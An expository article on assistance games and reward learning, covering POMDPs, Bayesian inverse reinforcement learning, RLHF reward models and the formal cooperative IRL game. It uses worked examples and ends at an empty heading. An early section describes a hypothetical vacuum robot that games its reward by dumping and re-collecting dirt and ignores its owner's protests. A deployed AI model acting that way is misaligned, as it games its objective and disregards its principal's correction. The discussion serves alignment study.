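# Assistance Games and Reward Learning: How Planning over Future Human Feedback Changes an Agent's Behaviour

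## Fixed, learned and hidden reward functions

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing at first what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory, described it on the podcast AXRP as a decision problem with two players, a human and an AI system, who share a goal. The human knows the goal, and the system has to learn it from their interactions. Researchers use the model to study the practical problem that people are bad at writing down what they want in a form a machine can optimise. A machine that optimises the wrong thing well can do a lot of damage.

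The main alternative to an assistance game is reward learning, in which engineers first estimate what the person wants and then build a system that pursues the estimate. The two designs share most of their mathematics, but only in an assistance game can the machine plan around what the person may tell it later.

### States, actions, rewards and beliefs

Both designs grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that deals with choosing actions in sequence. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic arrangement as a loop in which an agent picks an action, its environment responds with an observation, and the agent picks again. For example, the agent might be a robot that cleans the floors in Alice's flat. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, which rooms are dirty and how full its bin is. The robot's actions might include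 moving, sucking up dirt, emptying the bin and asking Alice a question. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. When the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

A reward function gives a number to each outcome or action, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Since chance plays a part (the cat walks in with muddy feet), the quantity to maximise is the expected total. Most treatments also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π from a starting state $s_0$ is then

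$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) offers a second reading of the same formula: at every step there is a 1−γ chance that the process ends for good and pays nothing more. At 0.99 that comes to a one in a hundred chance per step. On either reading delay has a price, and waiting for Alice to come home and answer a question is a delay.

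In practice the robot cannot see the dirt behind a closed door, though we have assumed so far that it sees everything. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, and the agent gets only observations that depend on the state. Murphy treats the MDP as the simplification in which the observation reveals the whole state. An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden part, and update it by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

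The hidden part need not be dirt. It can be a preference. Suppose papers cover the floor of Alice's study, and she either wants them stacked or wants them left alone. Call the unknown quantity θ, the hidden reward parameter: it fixes which reward function is truly Alice's. The robot starts at even odds. Then Alice leaves for work and shuts the study door. Suppose that people who want a room left alone shut the door 80% of the time, and people who want it tidied do so 20% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

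$$P(\text{leave alone} \mid \text{door shut}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

If Alice shuts the door again the next day, and the two days are independent given θ, the robot's belief rises to 0.94. The 80% and the 20% are the robot's human model, its assumption about how a person with a given θ behaves. The inference depends on this model, so the belief would still rise to 0.94 if Alice were shutting the door to keep the cat out.

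In a POMDP, the agent cannot observe the full state, so its policy chooses actions based on its belief about the state. An action can therefore be worth taking for the observation it provides. For example, opening a door to look for dirt collects no dirt, but it may raise the expected total reward. The reward function does not need a separate bonus for gathering information to produce this behaviour.

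### The reward written by hand

A designer can give the robot its objective in three ways. She can write the reward function herself. She can estimate it from feedback (anything Alice says or does that is evidence about θ) and have the robot optimise the estimate. Or she can leave θ hidden and let the robot learn about θ while it works.

Designers traditionally write the reward function by hand, and the stock example of how this can go wrong is a vacuum cleaner. Suppose the designer awards one point for each unit of dirt collected. Russell and Norvig (1995) pointed out in a footnote to their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a version from a later edition, in which the robot repeatedly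 dumps and cleans up the same dirt.

Suppose the flat holds five units of dirt, the robot can collect one per step, and γ is 0.99. A robot that cleans the flat and stops earns about 4.9 points. If it instead goes on to alternate between tipping out one unit and collecting it, it earns about 52. No part of the robot has malfunctioned, and a better planner is more likely to find the second policy.

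Russell and Norvig recommended rewarding a clean floor instead, though they noted that cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. This fixes the dumping but not anything else the designer forgot. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that systems trained by reinforcement learning optimise only the features in the reward function and are indifferent to the rest. If the reward function has no term for vases, the agent gets no penalty for breaking one on the shortest route to the dirt.

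Both failures would matter less if the robot had a reason to check with Alice, but it has none, because its planner treats the reward function as a complete specification of the task. Suppose Alice sees it tipping dirt onto the carpet and shouts at it to stop. The planner treats her shout like any other event in the environment, relevant only if it affects how much dirt the robot will collect later. The shout cannot count as evidence that the reward function is wrong, because the robot has no uncertainty about the reward function. Asking Alice what she wants would use up a step and could never improve the plan, so the optimal policy leaves it out. The robot might still ask her where the dirt is, because it doesn't know and the answer would help it collect more.

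The designer of a hand-written reward will often notice the problem and rewrite the formula. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave this process a good deal of credit, since researchers have long adjusted objectives by trial and error until the behaviour looked right. But they did so in laboratories, where a bad run breaks some hardware at worst. Outside the laboratory, he said, it is often important to get the details right the first time. The designer's corrections are also not part of the robot's mathematical model, so the robot doesn't account for them when it plans.

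### The reward estimated, and the reward left hidden

Inferring a reward function that would account for observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell explains it as planning in reverse, since a planner starts with a reward function and produces a course of action. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They also described its main obstacle, that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a function that awards zero to everything makes every course of action optimal, so it fits whatever Alice does. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidates, favouring reward functions that most sharply distinguish the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

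A robot that correctly estimates a person's reward function can still go wrong by adopting it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot that inferred Alice's love of coffee from watching her in the morning, and then adopted her reward function, would try to get coffee for itself, when its objective should be that Alice gets hers. They regard this flaw as easy to fix. A harder problem is that in two-stage reward learning, the robot optimises its estimate with no further learning. The estimate may be far better than a hand-written formula, but it plays the same role, so the robot again treats Alice's protests as events in the environment rather than as evidence about what she wants.

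The third way treats θ as an unobserved part of the state, like the dirt behind the door. The robot's objective is always to maximise the total reward according to the true θ, whatever that turns out to be. Alice's shout is now evidence about the quantity the robot is maximising. It lowers the probability of every reward function under which she would have been content with the dumping, and the policy shifts accordingly. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the podcast TalkRL that learning about θ is instrumental in such a system. The agent gathers information about θ when it predicts that the information will help it earn more reward under θ later.

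The designer still has to supply the set of candidate reward functions, their starting probabilities and the human model. If every candidate rewards the amount of dirt collected, the robot will go on dumping dirt however much Alice objects. But the designer no longer has to name the right reward function in advance, provided that it is among the candidates and that the human model lets the robot interpret Alice's behaviour roughly correctly.

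### Where the models came from

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the worry that a machine will pursue the wrong purpose to Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we desire. Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inverse reinforcement learning suggested a remedy. Some AI safety researchers drew from it an ambitious plan to run inverse reinforcement learning on a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. One of them recalls this plan as a "very naive sketch" in *Post mortem ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*.

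A second line of work began with the more modest aim of software that could help office workers and people with dementia. In 2007, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, modelled the helper's task as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. The longer journal version of 2014 gives the example of an assistant that sees the kitchen and every move a cook makes, but not which dish the cook has in mind. The model treats the human as part of the environment, with a fixed way of behaving for each goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues joined the two lines of work in 2016 with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human is a second player who may act differently because a robot is watching and may choose to teach it. Hadfield-Menell calls this two-player setup the simplest base case of an assistance game.

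In 2020 Shah and colleagues compared the approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. Shah said on TalkRL that the general idea was not new. The paper was meant to explain why models that others had proposed were preferable to reward learning. Later work has addressed scale and guarantees. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes earlier assistance games as small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible values of θ, and uses an environment with about $10^{400}$. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two parties play repeatedly. Russell is a co-author, as he was of the 2000 and 2016 papers.

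### Training a system and running it

In this literature, "learning" can mean the training engineers do before they release a system, or any learning the released system does about its particular user. Shah said on TalkRL that his comparison is more about how the deployed system reasons, that is, how it gets from what it has observed to its next action, than about how engineers trained it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training AI assistants, makes the two easy to confuse. People compare samples of a system's output, engineers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and then they train the system to score well on it. This training process is two-stage reward learning, but it does not determine how the finished system behaves. Shah argues that engineers can use human feedback to train either a system that acts like the helper in an assistance game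 or one that acts like a reward learner.

Suppose the manufacturer of Alice's robot trains it on the verdicts of human raters and then freezes its software before shipping. If the raters preferred runs in which the robot asked before touching anyone's papers, the shipped robot may ask Alice, store her answer in its working memory and act on it, even though its software stays the same. If they preferred robots that finished quickly and kept quiet, the same training procedure produces a robot that acts on a general guess about what people like. So an objection to two-stage reasoning in a deployed robot applies to RLHF only if RLHF in fact produces that kind of reasoning, which the objector has to show.

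*AssistanceZero* draws the line differently from Shah, presenting assistance games as an alternative paradigm for training AI assistants, with RLHF as the baseline to outperform. The two usages are compatible, since engineers can train a policy in a simulated assistance game and then deploy it to infer a real user's θ as it works. But a result that favours one training method over another is a different kind of evidence from an argument about how a deployed agent should reason, even when both use the term "assistance".

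Continual retraining blurs the distinction further. Hadfield-Menell remarked on AXRP that only academics collect their data, stop, and run a final test; in practice, developers keep adjusting a model as new data arrive and their goals change. A system retrained this way receives feedback after release, but it behaves like the helper in an assistance game only if it chooses actions based partly on what it expects to learn later.

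## Reward learning in two stages

In two-stage reward learning, one part of the system infers what Alice wants and another part acts on the result. Information passes only once, from the first part to the second.

### From feedback to a policy

The designer begins by fixing the candidate values of θ, a starting probability for each, and a human model. During the learning stage the system gathers a body of feedback, D, which might be a week of watching Alice tidy up or a few hundred answers to questions. Bayes' rule turns the feedback into a belief,

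$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(D)},$$

where the human model supplies $P(D \mid \theta)$, the probability that a person with parameter θ would have produced that feedback. Many systems then reduce the belief to a point estimate, a single value of θ, and throw the rest away.

The acting stage belongs to the planner. If it receives the whole belief, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value,

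$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P(\theta \mid D)}\big[V_\pi(\theta)\big],$$

where $V_\pi(\theta)$ is the value of policy π if Alice's parameter is θ. If it receives a point estimate, it maximises the value under that one reward function. Either way the belief stays frozen from here on.

Many kinds of feedback fit this procedure. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single formalism that treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to choose what her reward function favours. When Alice demonstrates a route through the flat, she chooses it from all the routes she could have taken, and when she pushes the robot away, she chooses that over letting it carry on. In practice, though, RLHF relies so heavily on comparisons between pairs of outputs that people often treat "RLHF" and "pairwise comparison"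 as synonyms, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

### What the planner receives

Methods differ in how much of the belief about the reward function they pass from the first stage to the second. Only some versions of inverse reinforcement learning keep this belief. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued for keeping it, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

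Their human model assumes that the expert, the person whose behaviour the robot observes, usually chooses good actions but sometimes slips. The probability that the expert takes action a in state s is proportional to

$$e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward for taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards, and α is the robot's confidence in the expert's skill. If α is 1 and one action is worth two points more than another, the expert is about seven times as likely to take it. If α is 0, her behaviour carries no information about what she wants. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed actions gives $P(D \mid \theta)$. The resulting belief is too complicated to write down, so the algorithm draws a large sample of reward functions from it. On randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, the method came closer to the true rewards than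 Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000, and it produced better policies.

Ng and Russell's algorithm returns a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, this function is the most probable one, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, under a prior that favours rewards close to zero in most states. Users of the Bayesian method often end up with one function too. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes extracting it either by averaging the sampled reward functions or by taking the MAP estimate.

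Preference comparisons need a different human model, because the person judges behaviour instead of producing it. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that Alice prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

When the clips differ by one point of reward, the rater picks the better one 73% of the time, and when they differ by three points, 95% of the time. Adding ten points to both clips doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only relative rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the right answer is obvious.

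The Bradley-Terry model says nothing about whether to keep uncertainty, and one could compute a full belief from it. Standard RLHF does not. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline for language models. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers that people have written. They then fit the reward function, here a neural network called a reward model, by choosing the parameters that make the observed comparisons most likely. Finally they train the language model to maximise

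$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The second term charges the new policy π for drifting away from the imitation-trained policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and τ sets the price. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The penalty is a rough substitute for the discarded uncertainty. It depends on how far the policy has moved, and takes no account of whether a thousand comparisons or none support the score in the place it has moved to.

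Some RLHF systems do track the reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for doing this, identifies ensembles as the main approach. Engineers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different starting points, then use the models' average score as the reward and their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They can use the disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect next, or subtract it from the reward so that the policy avoids answers whose value is uncertain. According to *RewardUQ*, most reward models still produce a single number, with no measure of uncertainty.

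Liu and colleagues also cover "one-stage" methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods are no closer to an assistance game, because their objective still doesn't account for learning more from the user later.

### Why the mean reward is enough when feedback has ended

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy under a belief over reward functions is the best policy for the mean reward function. Once feedback has ended, a planner that maximises expected reward therefore needs only the mean of its belief.

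The proof is short. Fix a policy π, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the number of times it visits state s on average, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy under a reward function R is a weighted sum,

$$V_\pi(R) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, R(s).$$

The weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on R. Averaging over the possible reward functions therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(R)] = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s)] = V_\pi(\mathbb{E}[R]).$$

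Every policy has the same expected value under the belief and under the mean reward function, so both give the same ranking of policies. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same argument to show that the optimal policy for the mean reward function also minimises expected regret, the average shortfall against a robot that knew the true reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the result in 2016 to games with a learning phase, in which the human and the robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. They proved (Theorem 2) that in the deployment phase the robot should maximise reward for the mean θ of its belief.

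One example is a robot that helps a person make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1−θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1, and the robot starts with a uniform belief over that range. The person goes first, making two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each item if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if θ is above 2/3. The robot watches and then makes either 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips.

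If she makes two staples, the robot's belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 5/6, or 75 points in expectation. The other cases work the same way:

| The robot makes | She made two staples (mean θ = 1/6) | She made one of each (mean θ = 1/2) | She made two paperclips (mean θ = 5/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | **75** | 45 | 15 |
| 50 of each | 50 | **50** | 50 |
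| 90 paperclips | 15 | 45 | **75** |

The learning phase raises the robot's expected score from 50 points to about 66.7. Without it, the robot would have to act on a mean of 1/2 for θ. After the learning phase, the expected score is 75, 50 or 75 points, each a third of the time. A robot that knew θ exactly would average about 67.8, so one look at two items provides nearly all the benefit of knowing θ.

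Suppose one robot is certain that θ is 1/2, another believes that it lies somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3, and a third has learned nothing and spreads its belief over the whole range. All three make 50 of each. The third robot may be badly wrong, since if θ is really 1 it earns 50 points where 90 were available, but its behaviour doesn't reveal this. An agent that is uncertain but expects no more feedback acts as if the mean reward were certain. Uncertainty alone does not make it cautious or give it a reason to check with the person.

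The theorem requires the planner to judge policies only by expected reward, so it does not cover a risk-averse planner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It also requires that the robot's path through the environment not depend on θ. Otherwise, the weights $d_\pi(s)$ would change with the reward function and the first step of the proof would fail. Feedback during the acting stage creates this dependence, because Alice's answers depend on θ and the robot's next move depends on her answers.

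The mean reward function can also differ from the reward function at the mean θ. They are the same in the office example because the reward there is linear in θ. Suppose instead that θ is the temperature Alice wants in her bedroom, either 18 or 22 degrees with equal probability, and that she gets one point if the room is at that temperature and nothing otherwise. A robot that maximises the reward function at the mean θ sets the room to 20 degrees, which is certain to earn nothing. The mean reward function gives half a point each to 18 and 22, so a robot that maximises it picks one of them and has an even chance of being right.

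Another objection to the mean reward function is that it can lead to a policy inconsistent with the expert's behaviour. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports this earlier finding and presents the MAP estimate as the alternative. The finding is correct, as a variation on the office example shows. Let θ be either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. A person with either value would want the robot to make only her favourite item, which would earn 81, rather than 50 of each. But the robot doesn't know which item is her favourite. If it guesses, it earns 81 or 9, for an average of 45, while making 50 of each earns 50 for certain.

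If the odds shift slightly, to 51% for 0.1, the MAP estimate is 0.1 and a robot that relies on it makes 90 staples, for an expected 45.7 points. A robot that uses the mean still makes 50 of each. The mean is a poor result for someone who wants to explain the expert's behaviour, as in anomaly detection, if it fits none of that behaviour, but it is the better summary for a robot that has to act on what it knows. How much the robot loses by discarding uncertainty therefore depends on which point estimate it uses.

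### Choosing queries and alternating the stages

In the basic procedure, the system learns from whatever feedback it receives. In active reward learning, it chooses its own queries during the learning stage, so that it asks the person questions whose answers it cannot already predict. This requires some measure of uncertainty, so the system has to maintain a belief over reward functions, or an ensemble in place of one, until it finishes asking, even if it will then pass only a point estimate to the planner.

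The queries can come from several places. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) constructs new pairs of behaviours, in batches, for a person to compare. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) searches a fixed set of recorded behaviour for the most informative pairs, so the agent doesn't have to act in the environment to produce them. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to compare reward functions instead, and their system updates its belief after each answer. They aimed to structure the trial and error by which designers usually adjust a reward function. All of these methods choose queries for what the answers would reveal about the reward, but how best to score a query is a separate question. A poor scoring method can do harm. Christiano and colleagues chose the clips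 on which their ensemble disagreed most, and in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random.

Interleaved reward learning alternates between a learning stage and an acting stage, and neither takes account of the other. Christiano and colleagues built the best-known example, in which three processes run side by side. The agent acts and adjusts its policy to earn more of the currently estimated reward. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and sends pairs of them to a person, who picks the better one. The system also refits its reward estimate, a neural network, to all the comparisons so far, and the agent carries on with the new estimate.

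In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each. With human raters, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

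In the same experiments, Christiano and colleagues tested the strict two-stage schedule directly by gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Clips from early training show a clumsy agent, and as its policy changes, it reaches situations that the raters never saw, where the reward estimate is little more than a guess. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to be given throughout reinforcement learning rather than supplied once.

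That is good evidence for collecting feedback throughout training, but it does not show that the agent plans around that feedback. At each moment the policy maximises the current reward estimate as though no more comparisons were coming. Christiano and colleagues suggest that their work could count as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human may only state preferences. This describes the situation fairly, but their algorithm alternates between two simpler problems instead of solving the game.

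### What the separation buys

The main argument for keeping the stages apart is that two simpler problems are often easier to solve than one hard one. Christiano and colleagues write that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". Once the reward model supplies a number for each step, the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and engineers can use any algorithm that suits the task. The mean-reward theorem gives this separation some theoretical support, because after the last piece of feedback the planner can use a single reward function and need not track a belief.

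The separation also saves a great deal of human time. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score. A reward model can score all of it after a person has judged a small sample. Christiano and colleagues asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and estimated that a separate reward model cut the human interaction needed by a factor of roughly a thousand. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing cost about $25.

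A reward function can also remain useful when the policy it was first used to train no longer is. Ramachandran and Amir call it the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task. If Alice moves house, a policy that consists of routes through her old flat is useless, but a reward function for clean floors and undisturbed papers still applies, and the robot can use it to compute new routes. Language model developers can similarly use the same reward model to train with different reinforcement learning algorithms, or to pick the best of several answers from a finished system. The Pong result shows a limit to this reuse. A reward model may be wrong about situations that were missing from its comparisons, and a new environment is likely to contain many of them.

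Finally, engineers can examine the reward function before any agent acts on it. If it is a weighted sum of a few features, such as dirt removed, papers moved and vases broken, a designer can read the weights and notice that the one for vases is zero. Modern reward models are harder to read because they use many more features, and those features have no labels. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, supplies 4,096 features to a reward model built on top of it.

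Engineers can still test such a model on comparisons held back from training. *RewardUQ* counts how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly and how often it is confidently wrong, meaning it ranks the worse answer higher and its margins of error for the two scores do not overlap. If the model fails, engineers can collect more data and retrain it before any policy has learned to exploit it. A pass is less informative, because the held-back comparisons cover only answers people have already judged, and a policy trained against the model may produce answers quite unlike them.

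## What an assistance game is

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the formal definition of an assistance game that later papers still use with small changes. They wrote the game as

$$M = \langle S, \{A_H, A_R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

Suppose Alice comes into the kitchen one morning wanting coffee, tea or orange juice, and the robot does not know which. The symbols then stand for the following:

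- $S$ is the set of world states. A state records whether the kettle is full, which tins are empty and who is holding what.
- $A_H$ and $A_R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. Alice can fill the kettle, open the fridge or speak. The robot can fetch a mug, ask a question or stand still.
- $T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$ is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the players take those actions.
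- $\Theta$ is the set of possible values of θ, the hidden reward parameter. Here it contains coffee, tea and juice.
- $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ is the reward, which both players share.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ together.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Alice observes θ at the start and the robot never does. Both players know the rest, including $P_0$.

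The robot receives the same reward as Alice at every step, but it cannot observe that reward. Its policy chooses each action based on the history of states and actions, which does not include rewards. If the robot could observe rewards, it could hand Alice a cup of tea, see the resulting reward and work out θ without watching what she does.

Because $P_0$ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, the robot can learn about θ from the starting state, before Alice acts. For example, a coffee grinder on the counter makes it more likely that Alice wants coffee. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* builds on this idea. People have usually been acting in an environment before the robot arrives, so its present state is evidence of what they want. A robot that simply optimised the reward inferred from this evidence alone would tend to leave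 everything as it found it. Shah instead uses the evidence to form the robot's starting belief about an unknown reward that it tries to maximise, so later interaction can correct that belief.

### Fetching coffee without wanting it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot adopting Alice's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. An assistance game defines the reward in a way that prevents this.

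Suppose Alice's behaviour fits the rule "one point when I have coffee". A robot that copies this rule and applies it to itself earns a point when it has coffee. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the state of the shared world, so the robot earns a point when Alice has coffee, whoever made it. If only one cup is left, the robot that copied the rule takes it, while the robot in the assistance game gives it to Alice.

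The shared reward also gives Alice a reason to teach the robot, since a robot that knows θ can serve her better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an assistance game with the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of his own. The robot in the game has, by assumption, no desires of its own, and the only obstacle is that Alice knows θ and the robot doesn't. The mathematics describes how a robot with the right objective would behave, not how to build one. If training produced a robot with some other objective, the results about assistance games would not apply to it.

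### One round of play

Both players see the current state at the start of each round. In the 2016 definition, they act at the same time, receive the reward and see each other's actions, and then the world moves to a new state. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first, so the robot can respond to her action in the same round.

In this turn-taking version, suppose the robot's belief b starts at 0.5 for coffee, 0.3 for tea and 0.2 for juice. Alice fills the kettle. The human model, $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$, gives the probability that she would do this in the present state for each value of θ. Say it is 0.6 if she wants coffee, since she sometimes grinds the beans first, 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.05 if she wants juice. The robot multiplies each belief by the matching probability,

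$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta),$$

and then divides by the total, here 0.58, so that the new beliefs add up to one.

| Alice wants | Belief before | Probability that she fills the kettle | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.517 |
| Tea | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.466 |
| Juice | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.017 |

Juice is now very unlikely, and coffee and tea are almost equally likely. The robot might put out a mug, which Alice will need for either. The kitchen's state then updates, both players receive the reward, and the beliefs in the last column become the starting beliefs for the next round.

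The same action can mean something different in another state. Suppose the coffee tin is empty and Alice knows it. If she wanted coffee, she would probably look for more before filling the kettle. If this lowers the probability that she fills the kettle when she wants coffee from 0.6 to 0.1, then seeing her fill it leaves the probability that she wants coffee at 0.15 and raises the probability of tea to 0.82.

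The new state of the kitchen adds no further evidence about θ, because T does not depend on θ. Fern and colleagues let T depend on θ, so their update includes one more factor, the probability of the new state under each θ. They find this dependence convenient for modelling simple communication, where the human's message changes some feature of the state.

The 2016 definition also keeps θ fixed for the whole game, though Alice may want coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday. A designer can let θ stand for a rule, such as coffee on weekdays and tea at weekends, or treat each morning as a new game with a new θ, much as Fern and colleagues draw a new goal for each episode. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the preference can change from one round to the next.

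### A human with a fixed policy

In the kettle example, Alice's policy was fixed. The human model listed the probability of each of her actions for every state and every θ, and the robot took the list as given. It could therefore treat her as part of the environment, and its problem was a POMDP with θ in the hidden part of the state. When the players move simultaneously, the probability that the robot's action leads from s to s′ is

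$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a_R) = \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R).$$

The sum runs over all of Alice's possible actions, so only the robot's decisions remain in the problem. After each step, the robot observes the new state and Alice's action, then updates its belief about θ.

The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues has this form. One of the systems they tested helps a computer user who is clicking through folders to open or save a file. The software observes the user's clicks but not which folder they are looking for, and it can offer shortcuts. The user's policy is an input to the model and need not be optimal.

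Fern and colleagues describe the assistant's situation as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal. The assistant starts each episode in one of these MDPs without knowing which. If it knew the goal, it could follow the best policy for that MDP and ignore the past. Since it doesn't, its policy has to take the history into account. For example, two users may have the same folder open, but their earlier clicks may point to different destinations.

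Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this fixed-policy problem an assistance-POMDP and treats the game as a generalisation in which the human also acts strategically. But Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, follow the definitions in Shah and colleagues' 2020 paper and use "assistance game" for the fixed-policy problem too. For them, a solution is the assistant policy with the highest expected reward for a given human policy, which game theorists call a best response.

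### Two policies chosen together

Alice cannot adapt to what the robot has learned if she follows a fixed policy of this kind, but in the full game she can. She knows the prior and has seen everything the robot has seen, so she can work out what it believes and choose her actions partly for their effect on that belief. She might hold up the coffee tin where the robot will notice it. Her policy becomes $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, \theta)$, with the robot's belief b as an input, and the problem is to find the policies for Alice and the robot that together earn the most expected reward.

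This freedom complicates the belief update, because the meaning of an action now depends on what Alice would have done if she had wanted something else. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate this with a person and a robot building a shape out of blocks. The person has one of two shapes in mind, and two blocks are already stacked. For shape A, the next block has to go beside the stack. For shape B, it can go equally well beside the stack or on top.

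Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 1/4, and the person puts the block beside the stack. If a person who wanted shape B would choose between the two good moves at random, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A} \mid \text{beside}) = \frac{0.25 \times 1}{0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4.$$

If she would instead always have put the block on top, to avoid confusion, the same move proves that she wants shape A, and the probability rises to 1. The correct update depends on the policy the person is actually following, which is one of the robot's unknowns in the full game.

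Two policies can be best responses to each other without being the best pair. Hadfield-Menell proves this with a robot that watches a demonstration and later has to choose between a region with lava and one without. The human is equally likely to like or dislike lava. The demonstration takes place where there is no lava, and several routes through the area are equally good. If she picks one at random, the robot learns nothing about lava from her choice and has to guess. If the robot ignores her choice of route, she has no reason to prefer one. Neither player can improve the result by changing policy alone, but together they could do better by using one route to signal "lava" and another to signal "no lava".

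The reverse code would work equally well, so the game can have several optimal pairs of policies in which the same behaviour has opposite meanings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe an optimal pair as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human observes θ, but a real Alice and a new robot have not coordinated beforehand.

### Reducing the game to a POMDP

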